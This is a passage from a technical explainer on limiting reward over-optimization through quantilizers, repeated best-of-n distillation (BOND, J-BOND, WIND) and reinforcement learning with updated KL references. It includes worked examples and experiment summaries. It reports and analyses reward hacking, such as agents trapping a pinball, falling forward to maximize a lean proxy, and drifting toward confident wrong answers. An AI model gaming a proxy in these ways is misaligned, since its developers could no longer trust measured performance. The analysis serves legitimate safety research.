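| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −49 |

With a base cost of 0.05, a developer who wants a meaningful guarantee should discard only the lower two thirds of the distribution. With a base cost of 0.5, plain imitation has the best guarantee.

Human demonstrations are attractive because there may be independent evidence about k. Pharmacists have answered questions about drug interactions for a long time, and researchers can study their error rates. There is much less evidence about actions whose harms appear years later or are never traced back to a decision.

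An estimate of k also applies to only one base distribution. If a developer trains a model to imitate the pharmacists, runs reinforcement learning on it against the reward model and then quantilizes over the resulting model, the pharmacists' error rates are no longer evidence about the expected cost of the new base distribution.

### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The proof requires costs that are never negative. If the proxy also misses benefits, a quantilizer can do harm by dropping them. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden effect of +100 and the other half −100. The effects cancel on average, so the demonstrations are k-adequate even with k = 0. If the proxy scores the second half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer returns only those actions, and the average hidden effect is −100. Any larger number could replace 100, so k alone doesn't limit the expected harm.

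If no hidden effect is better than +c, we can again bound the quantilizer's expected cost by counting any shortfall from c as a cost. The demonstrations then have an expected cost of at most k + c, and the quantilizer at most (k + c)/q. Even a small c can make this bound too weak to be useful. For q = 0.01, k = 0.001 and c = 0.05, the quantilizer's average hidden effect could be as low as −5.05, compared with −0.1 if there were no hidden benefits.

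Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under each assumption about hidden effects:

| Hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilize | Quantilizer's proxy score − k/q − c(1−q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximize the proxy or imitate, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest proxy score − c, or demonstrations' proxy score − k |
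| Unlimited both ways | Imitate | Demonstrations' proxy score − k |

The last case is serious for AI systems that act in the world, because ordinary decisions can have large good or bad consequences, and a capable system might be able to tell which ones do. MIRI's list of the weaknesses Taylor identified includes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The problem is less alarming because people who notice that a quantilizer has dropped a benefit can add it to the proxy, but they can do this only for benefits they know about.

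Repeated choices also weaken Taylor's guarantee. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each choice can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a whole sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. If a harm depends on the whole sequence, its expected cost can grow by the same factor. For example, suppose a system writes a 200-word answer by picking every word from the better half of the words a person might have used next. Each word can be up to twice as likely as it would be from a person, so the whole answer can be up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times as likely.

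Ranking whole answers instead and picking from the better half brings the limit back to 2, but selection at each step is weaker. For example, with two independent tasks whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q = 1/8, quantilizing each task separately gives an average score of 0.94 per task and a limit of 64 on the cost of the pair. Quantilizing pairs by their total score gives an average of 0.83 per task and a limit of 8.

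For independent tasks, the lower limit also applies to separate choices if the total cost is the sum of each task's cost. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the work. A coding agent might make forty edits that are each harmless but together open a security hole, and the separate costs would then sum to zero despite the harm. When earlier actions affect later ones, additive costs aren't enough, because a few permitted steps can lead the agent into situations that people rarely get into. The ceiling then has to apply to how often the agent ends up in each situation.

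### Three experiments with human players

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which he replaced the true goal with a flawed proxy or made a shortcut undesirable. He ranked complete human games by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate those games. He compared this network with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

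| Task | Human games | Proxy | True goal | What the reinforcement learning agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

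Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, and he and a student volunteer played the Hopper games. The pinball games came from a public dataset of people playing Atari games. In describing his methods, he gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, but he plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each quantilizer.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, while those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

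This doesn't match the theory, because the clear success came in Hopper, where there was no guarantee. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has the guarantee, because its hidden effect is a penalty and can never be positive. Carey reports that leaning forward in Hopper correlated with good performance among the human players, so the games with the highest proxy scores were also better games. The Hopper result is therefore mostly evidence that selection helps when higher proxy scores go with better performance within the range of human behaviour.

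The experiments are also a loose test of the theorem because Carey had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself, and his networks only approximated the quantilizer. With q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, so the networks had very little to learn from. A network trained on four games will often face positions that none of them contained, and nothing then keeps its behaviour within 1/q times the human probabilities.

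Another difficulty with the pinball data is that people who play pinball usually want a high score and improve with practice. The game's score was the proxy in this task, so the demonstrators had probably been adapting to it before Carey selected among their games. Human demonstrations are not necessarily independent of a proxy, particularly when people already compete on it, as they do on test results or sales figures.

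### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything a person might do. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The obvious way to build one is to train a model to imitate people and use its output as the base distribution, but this has problems whether or not the imitator is very good.

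A very accurate imitator may be almost certain what a person will do in a given situation. Suppose it gives one action a probability of 99.9 percent. Even if every alternative has a higher proxy score, a 0.01-quantilizer still chooses the usual action 90 percent of the time, because quantilizing can raise the alternatives' combined probability from 0.1 percent to at most 10 percent. With so little variation to select from, the quantilizer does little more than imitate the person while using more computation.

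A less accurate imitator has more spread, but some of that spread comes from its mistakes. If 1 percent of its outputs are actions no person would take, and the proxy ranks them first, a 0.01-quantilizer returns only those actions. The 1/q limit still holds relative to the imitator, but there is no limit relative to the person, who would take these actions with probability zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a related weakness in KL penalties measured from a learned imitator and proposes a more pessimistic imitator to address it.

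The limit on density ratios applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a quantilizer can also fail because useful actions are too rare in its base distribution. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer based on it succeeds at most once in 10,000, even though the system could solve the puzzle directly.

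Varying the circumstances can get more spread from an accurate imitator. People often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, and they might have taken it if they had seen the options in a different order or had just read something else. An imitator could predict the person's choice under many such small changes, and the mixture of these predictions would serve as the base distribution. This works badly when the change matters to the decision. For instance, varying the patient's age in a question about medicines would add answers that suit patients of other ages. People could also randomize some of their choices on purpose, though it isn't clear how they would do that well for complicated plans.

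Language models get their spread from a different source, the writing of many people. A developer can prompt one with a description of a careful pharmacist and treat its answers as the base distribution. Some of those answers will resemble the work of people who only thought they were careful. Asking for a more brilliant expert makes the answers more useful but moves them further from anything people have written.

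Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, points out that prompting a model can make the guarantee very weak. Models such as GPT-3 generate human-like text, so one can treat them as quantilizers, but with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. As in the original proof, restricting a distribution to an event of probability q makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion in human writing, the expected cost of the answers could be a billion times the average for human writing. Selecting the top 1 percent of the answers by proxy score would raise the limit to a hundred billion times that average.

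A developer can avoid the enormous factor by using human answers to that particular prompt as the base distribution, so that only the selection counts towards 1/q. The developer then needs to know the expected cost of those answers. They can collect and check human answers to common questions, but none exist for a request that nobody has ever made of a person.

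## Best-of-n repeated through training: how selection compounds

Developers usually apply best-of-n to a model they have already trained on some proxy, and that training may itself have consisted of best-of-n. Best-of-n takes n times as much compute as generating one answer. To avoid using that much compute on every query, a developer can train the model to give the answers that best-of-n would have chosen, then run best-of-n on the new model and train again.

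### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) presents Google DeepMind's method of best-of-N distillation. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model or procedure. BOND trains a model to match the best-of-N distribution, so that one draw from the trained model is as good as the best of N draws from the original.

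The training has two parts. In one, the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, as in rejection sampling. In the other, it writes an answer and receives the logarithm of that answer's estimated rank as a reward, minus a KL penalty. Imitation alone can leave the model's answers too spread out, and the rank reward alone can make it settle on too few.

Only the ranks of the scores matter, so an answer with an extremely high score gains no more than one that barely ranks first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more robust to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning. Using ranks doesn't help when the reward model ranks a harmful answer first.

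A large N is hard to reach in one step. Sampling becomes expensive, and small errors in the estimated ranks matter more because an answer's best-of-N probability depends on its rank raised to the power N−1. Sessa and colleagues therefore keep n small and repeat the process, using a copy of the model, the *anchor*, to supply the candidates:

1. Set the anchor equal to the original model.
2. Train the model towards best-of-n from the anchor for a fixed number of steps.
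3. Replace the anchor with the newly trained model and go back to step 2.

The experiments used XSum, a summarization task, with a fine-tuned T5 model as the original and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. Three runs each aimed at a single target, with N = 4, 8 or 16. Two others repeated n = 2 or n = 4 and moved the anchor every 1,000 steps. The single-target runs levelled off, the one with the smallest N first. This is expected, because the average log rank under best-of-N is −1/N and a model stops improving once it matches its target. The repeated runs kept improving, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2.

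Sessa and colleagues also plotted the average log rank against the KL divergence from the original model. The repeated and single-target runs followed essentially the same curve, so repeating a small n took smaller steps but didn't reduce the divergence needed for a given improvement.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2 and two anchor answers per prompt. An answer receives a fixed negative reward if it scores below both and zero otherwise. At each step, the anchor moves a small fraction of the way toward the current model. In tests on Google's Gemma 7B, this gradual movement produced the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with significantly less divergence from the original model. An optional KL penalty also slowed the drift, but it measures distance from the moving anchor, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on distance from the original.

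Google DeepMind used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, so anyone who runs best-of-16 on Gemma 1.1 is selecting from a model that has already had long training towards its own better answers. This training did not necessarily make the model more harmful. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7B version outperformed a comparable Mistral model on safety as well as instruction following. Google DeepMind may still use some form of BOND, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of it among the model's reinforcement learning methods and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar post-training approach.

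Later research has reduced the computation needed to repeat best-of-n through training and determined its long-run outcome. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) train on the chance that an answer outscores another from the same model, which is easier to estimate than the logarithm of a rank. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations and compared the result with their own variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78 between the first and third iterations, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. These differences are small, and the experiment doesn't show whether J-BOND's score fell because it over-optimized the proxy or because its approximations are crude.

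*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) groups both methods with others that fine-tune a model in advance to produce what a search would otherwise have to find for each query. One round of distillation can at best match best-of-N from the starting model, so any further improvement requires more rounds.

### Why the rounds multiply

If the proxy ranks all answers in a fixed order without ties, applying best-of-n to a model that has perfectly learned the best-of-m distribution gives the same distribution as applying best-of-mn to the original model. Suppose we draw m·n answers from the original model and divide them into n groups of m. The highest-scoring answer in each group is a draw from the best-of-m distribution, so choosing the best of these n answers is the same as applying best-of-n to that distribution. The chosen answer is also the highest-scoring of all m·n draws.

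The same result follows from ranks under the original model, because the best of n such winners ranks below u with probability (uᵐ)ⁿ = u^(mn). Ties don't change this result if the selector breaks them at random.

Quantilizers compound in the same way. The top q₂ fraction of a q₁-quantilizer's output is the top q₁q₂ fraction of the original distribution, so applying a q₂-quantilizer to that output gives a q₁q₂-quantilizer of the original. For example, selecting from the top tenth twice in succession is equivalent to selecting from the top hundredth.

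The same holds for options at a cutoff. Let C be the combined base probability of an option and everything ranked above it. The first quantilizer raises this probability to min(1, C/q₁), and the second raises it to min(1, C/(q₁q₂)).

Suppose a developer completes ten ideal rounds of best-of-2 training and then deploys the model with best-of-16, using the same reward model throughout. Each round doubles the effective n, so training gives the equivalent of best-of-1,024 from the original model. Best-of-16 at deployment multiplies that by 16, to best-of-16,384.

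| Stage | Equivalent selection from the original | KL from the latest sampler (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Largest cost multiplier from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2 |
| After 5 rounds | best-of-32 | 0.19 | 2.50 | 32 |
| After 10 rounds | best-of-1,024 | 0.19 | 5.93 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-16 at deployment | best-of-16,384 | 1.84 | 8.70 | 16,384 |

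Reporting only the last step gives a divergence of 1.84 nats and a cost multiplier of 16. Adding up the divergences of all the steps, ten at 0.19 nats and one at 1.84, gives 3.77 nats, which is still less than half of the total divergence of 8.70.

To see why, call the original distribution P₀, the trained model's P₁ and the final one P₂. Then

KL(P₂‖P₀) = KL(P₂‖P₁) + average over P₂ of log(P₁/P₀).

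The last term resembles KL(P₁‖P₀), the divergence of the trained model from the original, but it averages over the final answers instead of the trained model's answers. Best-of-16 favours the answers whose probability had already risen most in training, so the last term is 6.87 nats, while KL(P₁‖P₀) is 5.93 nats.

After the first few rounds, each round of best-of-2 adds nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence from the original, even though it diverges from its own starting point by only 0.19 nats. The total should therefore grow roughly linearly, and Sessa and colleagues report a linear increase for J-BOND. Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the divergences add up in reinforcement learning, which would give about 33 nats here, nearly four times the true figure.

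For quantilizers, the divergences do add up if no option straddles a cutoff. Ten rounds with q = 1/2 followed by one with q = 1/16 give a total of 10 log 2 + log 16 ≈ 9.70 nats, the same divergence as a single quantilizer with q = 1/16,384.

### A true bound with the wrong number in it

Suppose a harmful answer costs 1 and the original model gives one in every 100,000 answers, so its expected cost is 10⁻⁵. The deployed system's expected cost is then at most 16,384 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.16. A developer who knows that best-of-16 multiplies expected cost by at most 16, and applies only that factor to the original model, would wrongly conclude that the limit is 0.00016.

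The deployed system can come close to that limit. If the reward model ranks the harmful answers above all others, ten rounds of training raise their probability from 0.00001 to 0.0102, and best-of-16 then raises it to 0.151. The theorem about best-of-16 still holds, because 0.151 is less than 16 times the trained model's expected cost, which is 0.163.

Write c₀ for the expected cost of the original model, c₁ for the trained model and c₂ for the deployed system. The theorems establish that

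c₂ ≤ 16·c₁ and c₁ ≤ 1,024·c₀.

They don't establish that c₂ ≤ 16·c₀. The developer mistakenly put the original model's cost into an inequality about the trained model. The conclusion would follow if training had not increased the expected cost, which is possible. If the reward model ranks every harmful answer in the lower half, ten ideal rounds practically eliminate them. But the developer needs evidence that this particular reward model does so, for instance from checking a large sample of the trained model's answers.

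The 1.84 nats figure measures only the last selection step, and it is a similar mistake to read it as the total selection pressure from the proxy. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve starts from an untrained sampler. A developer who placed this system at 1.84 nats on that curve would put it near the beginning, but it belongs at 8.70 nats, close to the end of the range they tested.

Keeping n small in each round does not by itself prevent over-optimization, because selection compounds across rounds. Ten rounds of best-of-2 reach N = 1,024, and twenty reach more than a million. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward. They consider it an advantage that J-BOND keeps improving without committing to one level of regularization, but this also means that the total amount of selection depends on when training stops.

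Yang and colleagues show that if every output starts with nonzero probability and ideal rounds continue indefinitely, only the highest-scoring outputs remain, in proportion to their original probabilities. In the two-medicines example, where confident wrong answers start at 2 percent and the reward model ranks them first, five rounds of best-of-2 raise them to 48 percent and eight rounds to 99 percent.

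### Different proxies and imperfect copies

Real training seldom uses one fixed ranking. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind combined reward models based on human feedback with the results of running code and with correct answers to mathematics problems. When the proxy changes between rounds, the result is no longer best-of-N of the original for any N. The limits on the density ratios still multiply, because for every output x

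P₂(x)/P₀(x) = P₂(x)/P₁(x) × P₁(x)/P₀(x).

If the first stage makes no output more than R₁ times as likely and the second makes none more than R₂ times as likely, the two stages together make none more than R₁·R₂ times as likely. This holds for any proxies and any methods of selection. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to an ideal best-of-1,024 model can make no output more than 10,240 times as likely as it was under the original model.

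How close the true ratio comes to the product depends on how far the proxies agree. Take two rounds of best-of-4, for which the limit is 16:

| Second proxy | Actual maximum density ratio | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking as the first | 16 | 1.84 |
| Unrelated to the first | 16 | 1.27 |
| Exactly reversed ranking | 2.45 | below 0.90 |

Two unrelated proxies produce a lower divergence than a single proxy, but an output that both rank first still becomes 16 times as likely. Replacing the reward model between rounds therefore protects against an error only if the new model doesn't share it.

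The exact law also assumes that each model reproduces its target perfectly, which no real training run does. BOND updates its anchor on a schedule, whether or not the model has matched its target. With an update every 50 steps, 1,000 steps would count as twenty rounds and nominally reach best-of-1,048,576. A model that had moved only part of the way to its target in each round would be much closer to the original.

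Errors in the other direction, where the trained model makes an output too likely, matter more for safety. If an output has a probability of one in a million, exact best-of-2 can raise it to at most two in a million. If the trained model instead produces it once in a thousand answers and otherwise matches the target, its KL divergence from the target is only about 0.005 nats, and the divergence in the opposite direction is about 0.001. Both terms of BOND's objective would be almost zero, yet the output's density ratio for that round would be 1,000 instead of at most 2.

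Training can easily cause changes of this kind, because an update that favours one answer also affects related ones. In OpenAI's models, for example, a habit of mentioning goblins spread to responses that the reward had never covered. The product rule remains valid for the ratios that training produced, but nobody can calculate them from n.

Some of the model's movement away from the original may have nothing to do with the proxy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses a model that repeatedly trains on its own answers with no selection, and finds that sampling noise alone lowers the expected variety of the answers and that repetition greatly amplifies this reduction.

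The exact law also fails when the anchor moves gradually, as in J-BOND. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which covers a related method for training image generators on a reward, argues that averaging the reference model over time slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it unless something also keeps the model close to its starting point.

Outsiders often can't tell how many rounds of selection a model has already been through. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference training, and notes that developers can apply it before or after reinforcement learning. Even a developer with complete records would know only the number of rounds and n, and would still have to compare the model's probabilities with the original model's to measure how far they had diverged.

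Developers can limit the compounding by bringing the original model back into every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that training on a mixture of selected answers and answers from a reference model raises the expected reward while keeping the model near the reference. The share of original answers matters a great deal. If it is w, and R is the maximum density ratio after one round, the ratio after the next round is at most

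w + (1−w)·n·R.

With n = 2 and 60 percent original answers, the ratio never exceeds 3, so an answer that starts at one in a million stays below three in a million. With 40 percent original answers, the answer the proxy scores highest becomes about 20 percent more likely each round while it is rare, and eventually makes up a third of the model's answers.

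## Reinforcement learning with a reference model that is updated

In each round of best-of-n training, the number of draws limits how much likelier an answer can become. Reinforcement learning has no number of draws to set this limit, and only a KL penalty keeps the model near its reference. If developers replace the reference with the latest model, much as BOND moves its anchor, the penalty resets to zero.

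### The exponential tilt and its accumulation

KL-penalized reinforcement learning looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average score under π − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference and β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is the exponential tilt,

π₁(x) = π₀(x) · exp(score(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(score/β) under π₀. To see that no other distribution does better, we can rewrite the objective as

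β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π₁).

The first term is the same for every π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π₁.

Now suppose a developer makes π₁ the new reference and trains again with the same scores and the same β. The ideal result is π₁ tilted by exp(score/β), which is π₀ tilted by exp(2·score/β). After K rounds,

π_K(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(K·score(x)/β).

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* derives this formula to explain why training with a moving reference can lead to reward hacking. K rounds at strength β have the same ideal result as one round at strength β/K, so ten rounds with β = 1 are equivalent to one round with β = 0.1.

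In the example of the two medicines, suppose the reward model gives vague answers a score of 0, correct ones 1 and confident wrong ones 2. With β = 1, the shares change as follows:

| Rounds | Vague | Correct | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 66.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 13.9% | 86.0% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The ideal share of wrong answers stays at 7.6 percent with a fixed reference, however long the developer trains, but it keeps growing with an updated reference even though β stays the same.

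Like the law for best-of-n, the formula assumes that every round reaches its ideal solution. It also assumes that the scores never change, but they can change even when the reward model stays the same. For example, centered reward distillation standardizes scores among the outputs for each prompt, so when the outputs' raw scores become more similar, the same raw difference produces a stronger tilt.

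If developers use a different proxy in each round, the scores add up. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, train models that answer questions about images in three stages, from easy to hard examples, and reset the reference after each stage. They show that the final model approximates

π_N(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( (score₁(x) + … + score_N(x)) / β ).

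### Why the KL steps do not add up

The divergence is easy to calculate if the scores of the original model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this bell curve by exp(score) moves it one unit to the right without changing its shape. With β = 1, each round therefore raises the average score by 1.

The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means. This equals the divergence between the full output distributions, because the tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores. Each round produces a model whose divergence from the previous one is 0.5 nats, but after ten rounds the mean is 10 and the divergence from the original model is 10²/2 = 50 nats.

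| Rounds | Average score | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Outputs scoring above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 50.0 | over 99.9999% |

A developer who adds up the divergences from the ten steps gets 5 nats, a tenth of the true divergence. Best-of-n from the original model would need around 10²³ draws to reach an average score of 10.

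The exact relation is the one that also explained the compounding of best-of-n:

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + average over π₂ of log(π₁/π₀).

In this example, log(π₁/π₀) is the score minus 0.5. Its average over π₁, where the mean score is 1, is 0.5 nats, which is the KL divergence from the first round. Its average over π₂, where the mean score is 2, is 1.5 nats. The total divergence after two rounds is therefore 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 nats.

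The sum of the steps can also overestimate the total divergence from the original model. If the second proxy reverses the first, the model ends at zero divergence after two steps of 0.5 nats. If the two proxies are unrelated, the total is 1 nat. In general, for two jointly normal proxies with correlation ρ, the total is 1 + ρ nats. Ten rounds with ten proxies that all correlate at 0.8 would end 41 nats from the original, so changing the proxy reduces the total only slightly when the proxies are similar.

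Gao and colleagues assumed that the square roots of the divergences add up. This is exactly right for repeated tilts with one normally distributed proxy, although it failed for repeated best-of-n. In general, the divergences of the individual rounds don't determine the total, because it also depends on how much each round favours the outputs that earlier rounds had already made more likely.

The Gaussian example also has no cost multiplier. One round makes an output exp(score − 0.5) times as likely, and this ratio has no upper limit because normally distributed scores have none. If the harmful outputs are those scoring above 5, one round makes harm about 110 times as likely. With a threshold of 6, the factor is about 290, and it keeps growing as the threshold rises. Best-of-3 has a similar divergence, 0.43 nats, but makes harm at most three times as likely.

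A known score range does bound how much more likely any output can become. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the factor is at most exp(K/β) after K ideal rounds. With β = 0.01, a single round already allows a factor of about 10⁴³, so this bound is useless in practice. For a pass/fail proxy that the original model passes with probability s, a better bound is 1/s, however many rounds there are. As the number of rounds grows, the model approaches a quantilizer with q = s, which returns only passing outputs, in their original proportions.

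### Image generators with a moving reference

The experiments on centered reward distillation fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one, the reward measured how accurately an image contained the text the prompt asked for. The generator was then tested on other prompts with ImageReward, a model of human preferences not used in training. The comparison included two earlier methods with moving references, DiffusionNFT and AWM.

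| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Centered reward distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT and AWM without guidance achieved the highest text accuracy but produced much worse images. The figures for these methods come from early checkpoints, where the reward hacking was less severe. The moving reference can't fully explain these results, because AWM did well with guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely.

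A comparison within centered reward distillation tests the effect of the reference more directly. When the reference followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The generator eventually drew plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but omitted the rest of the scene.

To remedy this, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* adds a second KL penalty, towards the original model with guidance. The penalty is stronger for images with high rewards, where exploiting the scorer is a greater risk. In a separate experiment on image composition, adding the penalty to DiffusionNFT also kept the images closer to normal, with fewer white backgrounds. A stronger penalty generally gave better-looking images but slowed the improvement in reward.

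A simplified version shows how much this remedy can achieve. Let the penalty towards the latest reference have strength b and the penalty towards the original model have strength c, both constant. If the current reference is the original tilted by exp(t·score), the next ideal solution has the tilt

(1 + b·t) / (b + c).

With the second penalty, the tilt stops accumulating without limit over repeated rounds and approaches 1/c, the tilt that a single round with a fixed reference and a penalty of strength c would produce.

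With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the base strengths in the text experiment, the Gaussian example would reach an average score of 6.1 after ten rounds, instead of the 10 it would reach with c = 0. The average would eventually approach 10, with the model 50 nats from the original. A small penalty towards the original model therefore guarantees that the drift ends, but the final model can still be far from the original.

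### Restarting, continuing and mixing

Developers who update the reference often also collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this process over four iterations. The experiments used a language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and proxy reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, another reward model took the place of human judges. It had 7 billion parameters.

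In each iteration, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the large reward model labelled the preferences. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy from the same initial checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty of 0.0001, testing the policy on 2,000 other instructions during this training. Most results cover eight random seeds.

They compared three starting points for the policy in each iteration:

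- **Restarting** from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations was the most robust choice, and over-optimization decreased from one iteration to the next.
- **Continuing** from the latest policy did worst. The policy over-optimized again in the second iteration and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth.
- **Mixing**, which sets the model's weights part of the way between the previous starting point and the latest policy, improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting. It also failed to rescue the seeds that had over-optimized most.

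Policies that were continued or mixed began each later iteration at a much higher KL divergence from the original, because the changes from earlier iterations had accumulated. When Wolf and colleagues sampled preference data in the same way but restarted the policy, it improved in every iteration, so the choice of training data doesn't explain why continuing failed.

Retraining the reward model helped considerably. In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original policy. After four iterations with restarts, it stayed positive at high divergences. Training the reward model on the preferences from all iterations worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging several reward models was no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better when they were larger. The gains shrank after the third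 iteration, and some over-optimization remained under every method.

The formula for changing proxies suggests why a better reward model may not correct a policy that continues. Suppose the first reward model scores a bad answer 5 points above a good one, and each of the next three correctly scores it 1 point below. With β = 1 and a policy that continues, these differences add up to a 2-point advantage for the bad answer, which multiplies its original odds against the good answer by e², or about 7.4. A policy that restarts uses only the latest scores, which multiply the original odds by about 0.37.

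Wolf and colleagues point to a second cause, which the ideal formula leaves out. Long optimization had made the policy's answers less varied, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the policy still produces. Their penalty was also weak enough to make early over-optimization likely. The study is therefore stronger evidence against continuing from a damaged policy than against updating references in general. Restarting, however, discards useful learning along with the errors.

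### The case for updating the reference

A fixed reference can prevent a model from learning something useful. Suppose a model solves 1 percent of a set of problems and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the ideal model solves only 2.7 percent, however long training lasts. If the reference is updated to the latest model after each round, each ideal round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, so ten rounds would bring the success rate to 99.6 percent.

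A developer could in theory get the same result by lowering β, but actual training does not behave like the ideal solution. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the objective in long runs, so the model changes less and less. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimizer's internal state. Li and colleagues similarly argue for resetting the reference between stages because hard examples can cause large KL penalties or vanishing updates when the reference is far from the current model.

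In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the models against one reward model and used a larger one to measure how often the trained models' summaries beat reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
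| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, resets beat every fixed penalty strength that Ackermann and colleagues tried, including weak ones, so the benefit can't come only from the weaker effective penalty. They found that after each reset the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued past that point, the policy moved to a region where small changes to its weights affected the score less and the proxy agreed better with the larger reward model. They argue that training in such regions makes the proxy more reliable.

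On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two. For the largest, the win rate was 49.2 percent with resets and 52.8 percent with the KL penalty. A method that favours these flatter regions directly, with no KL penalty, reached 59.2 percent. Resetting the reference may therefore not be the best way to get the benefit.

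*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger effect in mathematics. Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 8,000 updates, using an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. When they trained it using their own method with a fixed reference, the model solved 33.0 percent of the test problems in a single run. When they replaced the reference every 160 updates, it solved 46.6 percent on average over three runs. The score with AGRO, a closely related method, rose from 41.5 to 45.1 percent, but the score with GRPO, a widely used method, was about 42.5 percent whether or not they replaced the reference.

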